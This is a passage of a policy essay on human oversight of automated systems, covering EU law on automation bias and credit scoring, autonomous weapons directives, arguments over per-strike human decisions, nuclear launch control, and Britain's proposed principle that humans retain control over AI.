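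Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it will work as written. The company that provides the system must make this awareness possible, but much of the bias comes from workload, incentives and habit in the workplace that uses it. The organisation using the system has a separate duty to appoint people with the necessary skills. Enforcement is also difficult, because proving that an overseer deferred too readily often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

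Awareness is a weak remedy in any case, since even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan missed many of the planted errors.

### Credit scores and the right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result, so the law often accepts that people are heard only after the decision.

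An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender responsible for the decision would be unable to explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have made no decision and so would not owe her an explanation.

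The judgment is based on what determined the outcome rather than on job title. It does not specify how strong the reliance on a score has to be, and agreement alone is poor evidence of reliance. Loan officers who follow a score 97% of the time may be deferring to it, or the score may usually be right. A better test would be to give them some scores that are plainly wrong for the applicant and count how many they reject.

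The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a later draft from the Council, where member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change.

### Oversight that protects the system

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. Yet the policies make it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because officials can answer every criticism by pointing to the human who has the final word. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility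 for the tool.

Green would move the main check on algorithms from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence through a democratic process, which could reject the proposal. This gives authority to people who can still affect the choice of system, rather than to a clerk who uses it one case at a time.

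The clerk may also be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits her description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. No one at Uber faced charges for the choices that had weakened its safeguards. But the operator had some control, because she could have watched the road instead of a television show, so it was reasonable to blame her, though not her alone.

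The more an employer withholds the conditions for effective oversight, the more blame should shift from the operator to the employer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had a minute to decide and no independent evidence. It would have been easy to blame them for a failure they had little power to prevent.

Green's argument is strongest against a policy that uses a human reviewer as its main safeguard. The best reply is that a mandate for human oversight need not make the reviewer the main safeguard. The AI Act treats accuracy and robustness as duties separate from oversight, so a developer cannot excuse an inaccurate system by pointing to its overseer. A mandate also forces companies to build in features that would be hard to add later, such as a working stop control and a display that a person can understand. And it gives regulators and courts a requirement they can enforce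 now, whereas abolishing it would not by itself create the public review that Green wants.

This reply justifies keeping mandates but doesn't show that they work. A company could still give its reviewers a stop button and a warning about automation bias, but assign them too many cases to review carefully, such as 400 a day. Regulators could address this by requiring companies to measure how many planted errors their reviewers catch. Green also asks for this kind of evidence in his proposal, so he and the defenders of mandates could agree on that point.

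### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Killing is the hardest case for moving a human decision earlier, because no appeal can follow it. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy. It covers weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator, as well as less autonomous ones, and it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

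The directive controls autonomous weapons mainly through decisions made before an attack. It does not ban them or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or setting requires a new review. During an attack, the weapon must keep to a time and area consistent with the commander's intent. If it cannot, it must stop or request input from the operator.

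Weapons are exempt from the senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers, an operator supervises them, and their intended targets are objects rather than people. This exemption is sensible because an incoming missile leaves little time to respond and has nobody aboard. But it depends on the intended target, and a system can misidentify what it is firing at, as happened when the Patriot's radar misidentified a crewed jet as a missile.

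Nobody has settled what "appropriate" means. Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 version for repeating the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. Other militaries are no more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The word is flexible enough to cover weapons as different as a ship's gun and a swarm of drones, but it also lets a military decide for itself whether it has complied.

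A US Senate committee proposed more specific rules in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would have to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an attack, include fail-safes for manual control and record how they chose targets. The military would also log failures and near misses. These records would help with accountability even where no one had time to intervene. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon budget request would cut by two-thirds the office that tests these systems.

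Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the military is preparing a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. It is doing so even though people do not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

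### Must a person decide each attack?

Ray Ramos thinks so, at least in close ground combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

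Ramos accepts that AI might have spotted a contradiction in the reports, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to misidentify. But on a street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that software matches patterns in such a scene but does not judge the child's intent.

His story is odd evidence for that conclusion, because the human judgement failed. Several sources agreed and were all wrong, as can happen with redundant sensors. The story is better evidence about accountability, because one identifiable person made the decision, knew why, and owned up to it within minutes. Whether that accountability justifies a higher risk of killing the wrong people depends on how much higher the risk is, which can't be determined from one firefight.

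Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, takes nearly the opposite view in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that a last-minute human override is least reliable in combat, where people are tired, frightened and short of time. In his example, soldiers see a white van after a report has linked one to a threat. They must weigh the risk of missing an attack against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro thinks commanders should set this balance beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it does not depend on how calm each soldier is.

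As a hypothetical example of his proposal, suppose 100 of 10,000 white vans carry explosives, and a sensor flags 95% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 dangerous vans and 495 harmless ones, so a flagged van is dangerous only 16% of the time. If the weapon also needs a second sensor to agree, with the same accuracy and independent errors, both sensors flag about 90 dangerous vans and 25 harmless ones, so a van flagged by both is dangerous 78% of the time.

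Redundancy has helped a great deal, but it cannot settle whether 78% is high enough to justify killing the people inside. Someone who considers killing innocent occupants nine times as bad as missing an attack should fire only above 90%. That ratio is a moral judgement that sensors cannot provide, and Santoro is right that someone with authority should make it before the shooting starts. One figure may not suit every van, since a van outside a school and a van on an empty road put different people at risk.

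Critics say that combat is too novel for a model to learn. Santoro answers that a situation too novel for a model with extensive data will probably also be too novel for a stressed soldier. His argument assumes that both have the same information, so it fails if the soldier knows something the model doesn't, such as a radio report that a family is leaving the area in a white van.

Santoro would still have operators watch for signs that the whole system is drifting, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, and intervene when it is. This is more realistic than having them check each shot, and he would give them software to help, but Bainbridge found that people are bad at watching for rare failures. A pattern would also show only after several attacks, when the people in the first few vans would already be dead.

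Santoro wants to extend the distinctions that military law already makes about accountability. Engineers, buyers and testers who ignored a known fault would answer for more than those who followed good procedures. This is fairer than blaming the nearest soldier. The danger is that everyone follows the procedure and no one has to explain why a particular family died. Honest mistakes can go unpunished today too, but investigators can usually find someone to question.

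The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), by Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, argues that having a human supervisor should not reassure either side. No single person can understand all the sensors, data and code, they say, and a remote supervisor also has to cope with a slow connection, as well as the familiar problems of speed, boredom and fading skills. Leins and Kaspersen would involve experts throughout a system's life, as Santoro would, but they first ask whether automation is the right choice at all, a question that is easy to skip once a design includes a human supervisor.

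The pressure on supervisors is already a political issue. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

A reasonable dividing line is how much can change between the last human decision and the strike. A commander who switches on a ship's missile defences for ten minutes in empty sea has in effect decided each shot. But a commander who releases a weapon to hunt for people in a city for a day has not decided each strike, because the weapon will encounter situations the commander never considered. Ramos's demand for a human decision is convincing for the weapon in the city, but unworkable in many cases like the ship's.

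### Nuclear weapons and the call for human control

Governments have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use them, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle. Under the Senate committee's draft, US law would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

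Supporters of human control, including Leins and Kaspersen, often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. The system had reported only five missiles, when a real first strike would probably have involved many more, and ground radar showed nothing. He had evidence from outside the system and used it in a situation nobody had planned for. Leins and Kaspersen say he had 30 minutes, but such a missile takes about that long to arrive, so he had to decide sooner to leave his leaders any time. His case doesn't show how often other people would judge as well.

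The stronger argument is that authority over a decision that could kill millions belongs to a country's political leaders, and they cannot sensibly make that decision in advance for circumstances they have not seen. Governments can also make waiting less dangerous. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can still retaliate after its leaders take time to check the warning, so it has less reason to automate the response.

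A ban on automated launch leaves a gap like the one in the SCHUFA case, because a president with a few minutes to decide may still draw strongly on an AI's assessment of an attack. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate draft did not include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately. For the decision to be human in substance, the president would need independent evidence as well as the final say over launch.

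Britain has proposed a much wider principle. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a "Manchester Compact" that Britain plans to pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The first of its four guardrails is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends.

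Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself with little or no human direction. For such AI, human control means authority over which systems anyone builds, and people have time to exercise it before each new stage. "Always" would be too strong a rule for individual decisions, because nobody can step in while an airbag inflates. The standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is preparing will have to specify which decisions the principle covers and who must be able to stop what. They will also need wide support. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the backing of the United States and China.
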